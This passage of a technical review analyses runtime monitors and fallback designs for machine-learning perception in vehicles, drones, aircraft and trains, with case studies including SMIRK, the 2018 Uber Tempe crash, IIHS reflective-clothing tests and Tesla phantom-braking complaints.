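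This is the costumed child of the first section in a much more ordinary form. Road workers spend their days beside moving traffic, and the designers had listed them among the people SMIRK would meet. (Whether production cars have trouble with high-visibility clothing is a separate question, which the section on public roads takes up.)

SMIRK is required to identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance, and its designers gave fairness a high priority. They checked it by sex and age, which do not isolate occupation or dress. They described children as the most troublesome group and analysed them at four ranges of distance. But within 80 metres, the system with its monitor missed the child in 294 images and the construction worker in about 2,600.

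The test was nevertheless well designed. If the developers had spread images of all eight people across the three datasets, the autoencoder would have learned to reconstruct work clothes, and the verification results would probably have looked as good as those of the internal test. Pedestrians on a real road would still have worn clothes that were missing from the training data.

For the same reason, the overall *r*ₕ of 1.8 per cent is a poor forecast. The two tests contain more than 300,000 images of people, but only five people whom the autoencoder hadn't seen. It worked for four of them and did badly on one, which is compatible with a true share of troublesome outfits between about 0.5 and 72 per cent.

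### Whether the monitored system met its requirements

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement. The table gives the verification results for the four that concern misses and false positives.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, per image | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed people within 50 m, per image | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
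| False positives within 80 m, per image | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeds the limit on false positives, but the system passes all four tests when the monitor is added. The limit on misses within 50 metres was so loose that the monitor could multiply them by 18 without making the system fail. On this set, the requirements allow about 6,480 misses within 50 metres but only 158 false positives within 80 metres, although the hazard analysis had rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe event. The designers took their limits largely from earlier work on pedestrian detection rather than from that analysis.

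Two of the passes are also doubtful. The fourth requirement, as the paper first states it, is that in 99 per cent of sequences no pedestrian is missed in more than one image out of five. That allows 1 per cent of sequences to fail, not 3 per cent, and the monitored system failed in 2.3 per cent. Under the original wording, the detector alone fails on false positives and the monitored system fails on misses.

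The monitored system meets the second requirement only on average. Each person went through the same 616 scenarios, so the construction worker must appear in about as many images within 50 metres as the child, who appears in 30,731. The system missed him in more than 8 per cent of those images, above the 7 per cent limit.

If the misses had been independent from one image to the next, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the five-image runs tested under the fourth requirement would have contained two or more. The actual share was about six times as high, so the monitor tended to reject the same person repeatedly, and voting would remove few of these errors. Since one rejection is final, the number of pedestrians lost depends on how many approaches contain at least one rejection. The construction worker's 2,546 cancelled detections average about four per scenario, but the published totals don't show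 whether they affected most of his 616 scenarios or only a small fraction.

AI Sweden, which hosts the data, calls the safety case "proof that SMIRK's ML component has achieved its safety goals" on its page *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*. The safety case is better evidence of how much such a case depends on the limits its authors choose.

### Whether the veto was worth having

The ratio of nine lost detections to each false positive removed looks very poor, in large part because of the make-up of the test. People appear in 97 per cent of the verification images, and within 80 metres the detector produced about 460 correct detections for every false positive. A real road could have a very different mix. The table applies the break-even rule to three mixes. In each, the veto is worthwhile only if one miss is less harmful than the number of false alarms shown.

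| Real alarms, as a share of all alarms | With the internal test's rates | With the verification test's rates |
|---|---|---|
| As in each test | 22 | 0.11 |
| 9 in 10 | about 550 | 6 |
| 1 in 10 | about 44,000 | about 460 |

If only one alarm in ten were real, the veto would be worthwhile even with the worse set of rates, as long as a miss did less harm than about 460 false alarms. This is a respectable case for the veto, and it would be stronger if the driver averted nine out of ten of the collisions that SMIRK failed to prevent, because the average harm from a miss would fall to a tenth. For a construction worker within 50 metres, however, the same calculation gives a limit below 100 false alarms.

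Nobody knows which row describes a real country road, and SMIRK's specification does little to settle it. Taken literally, its ODD contains no objects except a pedestrian, so every alarm would be real and the veto could only do harm. Borg and colleagues avoid this conclusion by treating the shapes as objects that can still appear.

The estimate of *r*ₙ is also fragile because it comes from only two grey solids in the verification test and two in the internal one. An autoencoder trained on clothed human figures should reject those easily, whereas real false alarms come from things like road signs, animals and shadows. The paper lists the narrow range of negative examples among its main lessons. The simulator shows only what somebody has scripted, and the detector learned to tell people from shapes only after the developers added the cylinders to its training.

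Raising the detector's confidence threshold would have been simpler than adding a second network and might have worked as well. The developers chose a threshold of 0.448 to give one false positive per 1,000 validation images, but the detector gave about four per 1,000 in the internal test and two in the verification test. A higher threshold would have rejected some of the shapes but, like the monitor, also some people. Borg and colleagues plot the detector's precision and recall at every confidence threshold, but they don't compare a stricter detector with a monitored one, so the tests can't show that the second network was needed.

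### What the simulated drives can prove

Borg and colleagues also tested the whole system in the simulator, with a moving car. They varied the type of pedestrian, starting position, distance, direction, and the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, which gave 2,430 combinations. They selected 25 scenarios that together include every pair of values. They reduced 324 combinations with shapes to 13 in the same way.

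The car braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and in none of the 13 with shapes. It began braking for each pedestrian as soon as the time to collision was below four seconds, but it still hit two of them. One was running towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had barely slowed from 16 metres per second when it hit them. The other started 15 metres away, and the car had slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second on impact.

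The system braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, but by the zero-failure bound of the previous section, it could still fail to brake for up to 11 per cent of pedestrians, at 95 per cent confidence. It braked for none of the 13 shapes, which gives a limit of 21 per cent on needless braking. Both limits assume a random sample, but the designers chose the scenarios to cover combinations. The system passed again when they repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10 per cent in the numerical settings, but close copies add less evidence than new scenarios would.

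The construction worker appears in four of the 25 scenarios, and the car braked for him every time. This is consistent with the image tests. Because the car started to brake on the first image it examined, the monitor had only one chance in each run to cancel the braking. If the monitor rejects 9 per cent of his images, there is about a 69 per cent chance that it would accept him in all four runs. Four successes can't exclude even a 50 per cent failure rate.

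The simulated radar was also simplified. All the pedestrians had the same radar signature, and all the shapes had the signature of a simple sphere. Borg and colleagues accept that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

### What later work adds

In *PCICF*, Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) judge that SMIRK's original images do not represent a city junction well enough, because they never show more than one pedestrian. Their extension, MoreSMIRK, adds 104 sequences with up to three people crossing from each side. They turn each crossing into a pattern resembling a bar code, then match crossings from real Canadian street videos against these patterns. They suggest that a robotaxi could use the method on board to recognize unfamiliar situations. It would detect unfamiliar movement rather than unfamiliar appearance, which might protect the construction worker, but they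 tested it for classifying crossings, not as a check on a car's brakes.

Members of the original team later moved on to real images. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, used three networks that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on Cityscapes images, which come mainly from German cities. They rejected individual pixels using the Mahalanobis distance, computed from the networks' outputs, instead of an autoencoder. They set a hypothetical requirement that the network label at least half of the image with an error of at most 15 per cent on the accepted pixels, where error is the share of the combined predicted and true areas on which the two disagree.

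On Cityscapes images from outside the training set, the best network met the 15 per cent limit while labelling 98.7 per cent of pixels. It labelled 93.5 per cent on images from Karlsruhe, in the KITTI-360 collection, 42.7 per cent on Audi's images from south-east Germany, and less than 1 per cent on American and Israeli images. Labelling half the pixels in the American and Israeli sets would have meant accepting an error of nearly 29 per cent. Differences in cameras and labelling explain some of the decline. But Henriksson and colleagues fitted the range of thresholds to each image separately, which they say a car could not do in operation, so these are best-case results.

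For one of the networks, a stricter threshold increased the error on several of the datasets because the monitor rejected correct labels instead of wrong ones. SMIRK's autoencoder failed the same way with the construction worker, but this case involves a different score, a different task and real photographs.

Henriksson and colleagues also write that rejecting a prediction only marks it as uncertain and doesn't remove the risk, and that the vehicle should then proceed with caution. When SMIRK's monitor rejects a pedestrian, however, the car continues as before.

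## A monitor that raises alarms or hands over control: braking, taxiing and landing experiments

In *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2023), the monitor can trigger braking, whereas SMIRK's can prevent it. The simulated car brakes if its camera network reports an object or if the monitor flags the image as unfamiliar, so rejecting the image of the construction worker would have stopped it.

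### Brake if either component calls for it

Yuhas and Easwaran recorded 100 clips of city driving in the CARLA simulator and drew rain onto the images at ten levels, from 0 to 90 per cent. The primary model was YOLOv7-tiny, a small object detector trained on images with no rain or 10 per cent rain. They counted images with more rain than that as unfamiliar, because the detector's performance began to decline at about that level.

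They tried two kinds of monitor. One was an autoencoder that, like SMIRK's, scores the difference between an image and the copy it produces. The other used only the encoder half, which compresses the image to 50 numbers, and checked whether one of those numbers was unusual. They chose the number that responded best to rain, so this monitor is more like a rain sensor than a general test for unfamiliar input.

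To judge the whole system, they used a *fault tree*, which starts from an accident and works back to the component failures that could cause it. The tree combines the two components' errors as in the earlier formulas for an alarm arrangement, except that either component can also fail by running out of time. The system then discards that component's work and takes no action on its account. The two kinds of error then go into one score:

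risk = 3 × P(miss) + 1 × P(false alarm)

Both probabilities are shares of all images. A miss has a weight of 3 because it can lead to a head-on collision, and a false alarm has a weight of 1 because another vehicle may hit the car from behind. A search program then looked for the image sizes and thresholds that gave the lowest risk without using more of the processor's time than the best unmonitored system.

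| | Detector alone, 4 images a second | With monitor, 4 images a second | With monitor, 3 images a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.634 | 0.210 | 0.274 |
| Detector's image size, in pixels | 192 × 192 | 160 × 160 | 384 × 384 |
| Monitor's image size, in pixels | – | 64 × 64 | 16 × 16 |
| Processor time in use | 93% | 92% | 66% |

At five images a second, no design was feasible on their hardware.

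The paper's advertised risk reduction of 42.3 per cent is the absolute difference between the unrounded scores (0.6337 − 0.2104 = 0.4233), written as a percentage. The relative reduction is about two-thirds.

The comparison may overstate the monitor's benefit, however. As printed, the formula for the unmonitored car counts every late answer from the detector as a missed hazard, even if the street is empty, while the formula for the monitored car counts a late answer only if an object is in view. If the calculations followed the printed formulas, the starting risk of 0.634 is too high.

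### Rain in four images out of five

Most of the remaining risk comes from false alarms. Since a false alarm has a weight of 1, the monitored car must be braking needlessly on somewhere between 10.5 and 21 per cent of all images. At four images a second, that is on average one needless braking command every 1.2 to 2.4 seconds.

Much of this follows from the test data, in which eight of the ten rain levels count as unfamiliar. If the test has the same mix of rain levels, the monitor flags every image it is meant to flag, and streets are empty equally often in all weathers, then empty streets can make up at most 26 per cent of the images. With a larger share, the false alarms alone would push the risk above 0.21. But a car that braked at every image would never miss a hazard, so its risk would equal the share of empty streets, at most 0.26. The monitored car would therefore be at best slightly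 better than one that never moves. If empty streets made up more than 26 per cent of the images, the monitor must have let many rainy images through.

The test also counts braking as correct whenever the image contains a vehicle or pedestrian, even one on the far pavement. Many of these stops would therefore seem needless to a driver in city traffic.

Ordinary driving has less rain and fewer hazards, which makes a monitor that raises alarms harder to justify. In the running example, the monitor added about four false alarms for each miss it prevented, even though hazards were as common as harmless scenes. If a miss counts three times as much as a false alarm, that monitor would do more harm than good.

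The risk model also assumes that errors in successive images are independent, although rain persists from one image to the next. It further assumes that the detector and the monitor err independently of each other, which could understate the monitor's benefit in this test. If the detector's misses are concentrated in heavy rain, where the monitor is most likely to flag images, the car would miss fewer hazards than the model predicts.

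Yuhas and Easwaran acknowledge the problem of independence over time. They also note that their risk figure is valid only if the test data contain the same mix of unusual cases as real operation, which may be impossible to ensure. A further limitation they mention is that they studied a car with only one kind of sensor.

### Two networks on one processor

The study's more durable finding is that a more accurate monitor could make the car miss more hazards by delaying the detector. Both networks ran on a Jetson Nano, a small computer with 2 GB of memory, whose graphics processor had to run them one after the other. The monitor always went first, because the detector would otherwise have occupied the processor for nearly the whole interval. Any time the monitor used therefore left less for the detector.

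The search program found a compromise in which the detector worked on smaller images than it had on its own. Tuning the two networks separately would probably not have produced this design. The autoencoder that rebuilt the whole image performed worse than the simpler monitor in every experiment because it missed too many deadlines.

More time per image did not reduce the risk further. With three images a second instead of four, the lowest risk was 0.274, even though the designers could have kept the same two networks and given them longer to finish. Extra time can do some harm in this system because a late answer sometimes suppresses a false alarm. Much of the difference is probably due to chance in the training and the search, which would make the second decimal place of these scores unreliable.

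The same competition appeared on a physical robot. *Demo Abstract* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2022) describes a live demonstration in which a small robot drove through a model town, with rubber ducks as pedestrians and confetti as snow. When each ran alone, the monitor took about 53 milliseconds per decision and the object detector took 163. When they ran together with the lane-keeping software, the monitor still responded within 800 milliseconds and stopped the robot in time, but the object detector slowed drastically, probably because the memory was full. This did no harm because the detector's results were only shown on a screen. In a car where either component can trigger the brakes, the slowdown could disable one of them.

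An earlier robot, described in *Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform* (2021), did worse. Its monitor stopped the motors if an image's score exceeded the 80th percentile of scores for familiar images, a threshold that flags one familiar image in five. Even so, Yuhas and Easwaran report that the monitor missed its deadlines and did not always stop the robot before a collision.

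### Taxiing with a position check

Stopping a vehicle at every flag is a very crude fallback. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents a more graduated one for an aircraft on the ground. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line of the runway or taxiway, and the steering follows that estimate.

Three monitors also estimate the same distance, one using satellite navigation, one using conventional software that finds the painted line, and one using inertial sensors that measure acceleration. A selector uses whichever estimate is currently most reliable. If the aircraft is too far from the line, or would be by the time it could stop, the system orders it to slow or halt. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some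 unnecessary stops.

The design also has a monitor that checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, but its flags can't stop the aircraft. The design uses this check only to decide when the aircraft can recover after another monitor has intervened. An unfamiliar image therefore has no effect while the aircraft stays near the line, and a wrong rejection only prolongs a stop. This limit is sensible because OOD scores have identified individual errors poorly in the experiments so far.

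The engineers tested the system with deliberately bad networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in the runs that Cofer shows. Collins Aerospace ran the project with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, using Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) describes the project as a demonstration of how such technologies could ensure safe operation. Cofer's presentation gives no error rates, so it is evidence that the design can work but not of how often it would fail.

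### Keep the fallback within reach

Halting is safe for an aircraft only if it can stop before it leaves the runway. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* turns this condition into a definition. A *recovery set* *R* is a set of states, such as "landed in a field" or "stationary", in which the machine can remain safe without the perception that has failed. If *y* is the information that still works, such as speed, and *π* is a simple controller that uses only *y*, then:

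*f*(*x*, *π*(*y*), *w*) ∈ *R* for every state *x* in *R* and every disturbance *w*

Here *f* gives the next state, and *w* stands for effects such as gusts of wind. Once the machine is in the set, the simple controller keeps it there.

The machine must also be able to reach a recovery set from wherever it is when the monitor raises a flag. The paper uses *model predictive control* (MPC), in which a computer repeatedly plans a short path, carries out the first step and plans again. At every step, this version plans one path towards the goal and another into a recovery set. Both must begin with the same action, so if the monitor raises a flag after that action, the machine has already started along the path into the recovery set.

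In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road, on which it must not land, to reach its destination. The planner slowed the drone until it found a path from which the drone could still reach safe ground on the far side, and only then let it cross. A simpler planner, which looked for a landing place only after the camera network had failed, landed the drone on the road. These simulations assumed a perfect monitor.

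The same paper tests an imperfect monitor in the X-Plane flight simulator. A network trained on 40,000 camera images from clear mornings estimated the position of a taxiing aircraft, which had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line. Each run began in clear weather that could then deteriorate. An autoencoder flagged unfamiliar images, and the fallback, braking to a standstill, required no camera.

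The researchers calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. They counted a perception fault if the network's estimate was wrong by more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees. If *n* calibration runs contain a fault and *δ* is the chosen tolerance, the guarantee is:

P(no timely flag, given a fault) ≤ *δ* + 1 ÷ (*n* + 1) + *d*

The last term, *d*, measures how far conditions in use differ from those in calibration, and in practice nobody can compute it. In this experiment the two sets of conditions were the same, so *d* was zero. With a total tolerance of 5 per cent, the monitor almost never stopped an aircraft whose camera network had stayed within the permitted error. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, no aircraft left its permitted area, and over 80 per cent of the aircraft that stopped would otherwise have failed.

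Up to a fifth of the stops were therefore unnecessary, even though almost none counted as false alarms. An estimate can be wrong by more than 1.3 metres without the aircraft leaving the runway.

SMIRK's monitor was also an autoencoder, but it did far worse on the construction worker. The main reason is probably that bad weather in the taxiing test made images unfamiliar and also ruined the network's estimates. In 20 example runs in which rain began after 20 seconds, every aircraft ran off the runway. Unfamiliarity was an excellent sign of error in the taxiing test, whereas SMIRK's detector still recognised the construction worker despite his clothes.

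### When choosing a fallback takes time

Some emergencies allow several fallbacks, and a simple monitor may lack the knowledge to choose well among them. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), a fast detector flags unusual scenes, and a language model then decides whether a drone should carry on or use one of its fallbacks. Until the language model answers, the planner keeps all the listed fallbacks reachable, which usually means slowing down.

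In all 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the landing area that the language model chose. The 2023 planner, which ignores the delay, succeeded in 23 per cent of them, and a planner that began looking for a route only after the danger appeared succeeded in 15 per cent.

The perfect score depends on the language model answering within the time allowed, which the simulation set at 1.5 seconds, and choosing correctly. When the researchers timed the components for a real drone, GPT-3.5 took an average of 3.1 seconds to reason step by step and GPT-4 took 18.9. At its average speed of 2.5 metres a second, the simulated drone would fly 47 metres while waiting for GPT-4. On written descriptions of unusual scenes, GPT-4 chose a fallback for 89 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Both models are now long out of date, and current ones would probably choose better.

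*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that does its slow computation before any emergency. During normal flight, a model that handles both images and text looks for possible landing sites, such as empty roofs, and another model lists possible hazards, such as fire or people nearby. Each of these steps took about 4 to 16 seconds on the drone's hardware. After an alarm, the drone only has to check its surroundings against the list of hazards, which took 0.011 seconds, and plan a path, which took 1.28 seconds on average.

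Ganai and colleagues flew a real quadrotor this way, though they tracked its position with a motion-capture system, which a drone over a city would not have. They tested hazard recognition separately, on data from a walking robot in a room under construction. The best language-processing network had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe scenes) of 0.90. The network that had done best on invented boating scenes scored 0.97 there but only 0.73 on the robot's data. Ganai and colleagues also note that their avoidance zones have a fixed size and their landing sites can't move, so the method doesn't yet cover a fallback such as merging into another lane of traffic.

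### Landing a failing drone

A drone that must land immediately has no time for most of this. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) gives detailed results for the landing system described earlier, in which a monitor can reject the sites that a network proposes and a parachute is the last resort.

They scored each site from 0 to 1, with 1 for any site that contained a road, a vehicle or a building. Each gain in the table is the average reduction in that score over 70 images. The table shows the gain from choosing a site over opening the parachute on the spot, and the gain from adding the monitor over choosing a site without one.

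| Condition of the image | Gain from choosing a site | Further gain from the monitor | Unsafe sites rejected | Safe sites rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 0.502 | 0.144 | 82% | 11% |
| Fog | 0.327 | 0.099 | 66% | 20% |
| Motion blur | 0.321 | 0.026 | 94% | 51% |
| Shifted pixels | 0.500 | 0.134 | 70% | 14% |
| Shifted pixels, stricter monitor | 0.500 | 0.053 | 81% | 25% |

Most of the benefit comes from having a better fallback than the parachute, and the monitor adds a smaller amount. The last two rows show that a more cautious monitor can make the drone less safe. The stricter monitor also rejects a site if the network is unsure whether part of it is dangerous. It caught more of the unsafe sites but added less than half as much safety, because it also rejected good sites and left the drone with worse ones.

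Another version of the monitor ran the network ten times on each site to measure the network's uncertainty. On undisturbed images, this raised the monitor's gain from 0.144 to 0.148, but it also raised the average running time from 2 seconds to 35, and a drone with a failing battery may not have that long.

### When the fallback uses the same sensor

The drone's monitor uses the same camera as the network it checks, but at a higher resolution. This helps when the network has overlooked a detail in a good image, but much less when the image is bad. With motion blur, the monitor rejected half of the safe sites and added almost no benefit, and in fog it accepted a third of the unsafe ones.

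*RailVQA* (2026) describes a fallback for automatic trains with the same limitation. In one example, the train's object detector reports nothing for 20 frames although a bicycle is lying on the track. The system marks the detector as unreliable and prompts a large model that handles images and text to disregard the detector's output and use the images instead. This model detects the bicycle and identifies it as a danger.

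This is weak evidence, because the instruction names bicycles as an example of what the detector tends to miss. The case also comes from a stress test, and a single success doesn't show how often the model would stop a train for an obstacle that wasn't there. But the case does show that a second reading of the same camera can supply knowledge the first network lacked. A second reading couldn't have helped if mud had covered the lens. The taxiing aircraft in X-Plane was better protected against that, since it needed no camera to brake.

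A fallback can also use information that doesn't come from a sensor. Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, simulated a train whose camera network looks for signals in a shunting yard. They tried two additions. One was a checker that examines each reported signal with conventional image processing and vetoes any it can't confirm. The other was a map of the signals. With the map, the train ignores reports of signals where none exists and stops if the network finds nothing where a signal should be. They ran each design 500 times.

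| Design | Average distance travelled | Runs without a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 6.4 | 100% |
| With the checker | 221.2 | 63.2% |
| With the map | 247.8 | 82.8% |
| With both | 216.8 | 63.0% |

The network alone was perfectly safe because it soon reported a stop signal that wasn't there, and the train stopped. The checker removed every false report but also rejected real stop signals, so more than a third of the runs became dangerous. The map let the train travel furthest and was much safer than the checker, but adding the checker to the map removed that safety advantage. None of these designs is close to being fit for service. Gruteser and colleagues drew their images from recorded videos to match the train's position, so the results don't describe continuous journeys.

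### How often a fallback can take over

The stationary train is an extreme case of a general problem. If a system runs for an average time *T* between handovers, and each handover puts it out of normal service for an average time *D*, then:

availability = *T* ÷ (*T* + *D*)

An aircraft that stopped needlessly once in every ten minutes of taxiing and waited five minutes for a tug would be available 67 per cent of the time. If it only had to slow down for 30 seconds while the monitors recovered, it would be available at least 95 per cent of the time with the same number of false alarms. A monitor that is too unreliable for a drastic fallback may therefore be acceptable with a mild one. The intermediate "slow" command in Cofer's design has this advantage, as does a rule for resuming normal operation. The planner in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* has no such rule,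 so a single alarm ends the trip.

Frequent handovers can also make a system less safe, because the fallback carries risks too. Handovers reduce accidents only if the share that prevent an accident is greater than the share that cause one of similar severity. In the X-Plane test, more than 80 per cent of handovers prevented an accident, so almost any fallback would have been worthwhile. If real faults are so rare that only one handover in 1,000 prevents an accident, the fallback must cause fewer than one accident in 1,000 uses. A stop on an empty taxiway might meet that standard, but a parachute descent over a city probably would not.

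Training the monitor on failures of the whole system is one way to raise *s*. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) first computes which camera images would lead the system to fail, then trains a classifier to recognise them and trigger a fallback controller. The monitor should then not hand over control for an unfamiliar but harmless image. But the classifier depends on the failures found in advance.

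A handover also has to come early enough, so *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) counts a dangerous flight as missed unless the alert comes a set warning time before the failure. It fitted monitors to sets of 50 unsafe runs and tested them on 500 trajectories, including some with sharp rudder movements. The monitor predicts where the aircraft will be at the end of the warning time and compares that prediction with the recorded runs.

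Engineers have flight-tested some of these designs. Ancel (2024) reports NASA flight tests of small drones with a safety layer that runs independently of the autopilot and can carry out an emergency plan, either automatically or through the pilot. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, presents a demonstration in which one test aircraft had to avoid another. A neural network and a conventional program each proposed an avoidance route, and the safety layer chose between them, including in a case with a deliberately defective network. It based the choice on the predicted paths of both aircraft, so it did not need to check whether the network's input was familiar.

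## What vehicles on public roads have shown

Public records rarely show whether a production car has an out-of-distribution detector or where its threshold is set. They do show what happened when another kind of filter controlled how the car braked for what it perceived, such as a built-in delay or a limit on how hard it could brake. These filters involve much the same tradeoff between false alarms and missed hazards as a detector's threshold.

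### A one-second delay in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h) with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a timeline from the car's data. Radar detected her first, and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, produced all the later classifications.

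| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
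| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The car tracked the woman from the first detection until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. The software also gave less protection to objects it couldn't identify. It assumed that any object labelled "other", meaning unknown, was standing still, and ignored it unless it was directly in the way.

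By 1.2 seconds before impact, Uber's car could no longer steer around the pedestrian. Avoiding her would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Uber defined any such situation as an emergency, in which the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms might cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to step in, but the car gave no alert when the delay began.

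After the delay, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, which it began doing 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the woman.

The delay alone probably made less difference than it seems. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the delay began. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force at once. But if it had braked only as hard as Uber's limits allowed, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Because a collision was unavoidable within those limits, the software would not have braked hard even without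 the delay, and would only have sounded the alert and begun to slow down a second earlier.

A correct prediction of her path would have made far more difference. When the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits. That stop would not have counted as an emergency, so the delay would not have applied.

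The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. In effect, the fallback relied on an inattentive person and didn't alert her in time. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

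After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the object's classification changed, and to brake up to the system's limit even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's software was driving. Either system could then trigger the brakes, as in an alarm arrangement.

### Reflective clothing

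Production cars can also fail to brake for a pedestrian whom a human driver would easily see. In *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, reports its tests of three 2023 car models. Each car drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) toward an adult-sized dummy crossing a dark test track. The dummy wore black clothes, black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, a reflective jacket with black trousers, or white clothes. The table gives the average speed reduction with low-beam headlights.

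| Car | Light at the crossing | Black | Black with strips | Reflective jacket | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 0% | 53% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 0% | 58% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 0% | 62% | 32% |

The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in time in every run except one, when the dummy wore the strips and the car slowed by 82 per cent. Across all runs, the Honda hit the dummy 84 per cent of the time and the Mazda 88 per cent.

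Under 20 lux, the lighting level that federal guidance recommends, the Mazda slowed by 84 per cent for the dummy in black, but didn't slow at all once the researchers added reflective strips to the same clothes. Poor visibility can't explain the difference. More light didn't always help, since both cars slowed less for white clothing at 20 lux than at 10.

IIHS does not know why the strips had this effect, but David Kidd, who led the study, thinks their movement probably confused the sensors. In SMIRK, the detector recognised the construction worker and the monitor rejected him. In the Honda and the Mazda, the perception system may never have reported a person, or a later check may have discarded the report. A track test can't distinguish between these explanations, because it records only whether the car slowed down.

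The tests also measured only missed hazards, so they show that a production car, the Forester, can handle reflective clothing, but not how often it brakes for nothing. The strips resembled those on road workers' outfits, but real safety clothing is usually bright orange or yellow, and IIHS wants further tests with the actual equipment.

### Braking for nothing

Complaints provide some evidence about false alarms. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes a four-year investigation into "phantom braking" in an estimated 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA had received 1,182 complaints and Tesla had received 25,731. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted 25,900, or about one for every 27 cars. It identified no crashes or injuries.

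The complaints concern braking while adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on. NHTSA treats this as separate from automatic emergency braking. The car typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at motorway speeds, with nothing ahead in its lane. Many drivers described sunny conditions with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

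Phantom braking was therefore easier to control than SMIRK's designers had expected ghost braking to be. If each complaint described one independent event, the zero-failure bound would put the crash rate at no more than about one in 8,600 events. This bound is rough because a complaint may describe several events and many drivers never complain. The rate could be much higher for full emergency braking, or in a car with nobody ready to press the accelerator.

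Tesla's data partly matched its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The company released two software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the problem. Reports eventually became rare, with 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 by the time the case closed on 29 June. Publicity may have caused some of the earlier rise, since complaints increased around a recall, the opening of the investigation and related news stories. The closing summary does not assess whether the updates made the cars miss more hazards. NHTSA took no action against Tesla but said that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

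Land Line's *NHTSA unveils automatic emergency braking proposal for light vehicles*, from 2023, mentions an investigation covering about 250,000 trucks from the 2017 to 2022 model years. NHTSA had received 18 complaints of emergency braking with no obstacle ahead, and in some cases the truck stopped completely in a traffic lane. It had reported no crashes from this at the time. The Teslas drew about 24 times as many complaints per vehicle, but a truck stopped on a fast road is much more dangerous than a car that briefly slows down.

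### A monitor that warned too late

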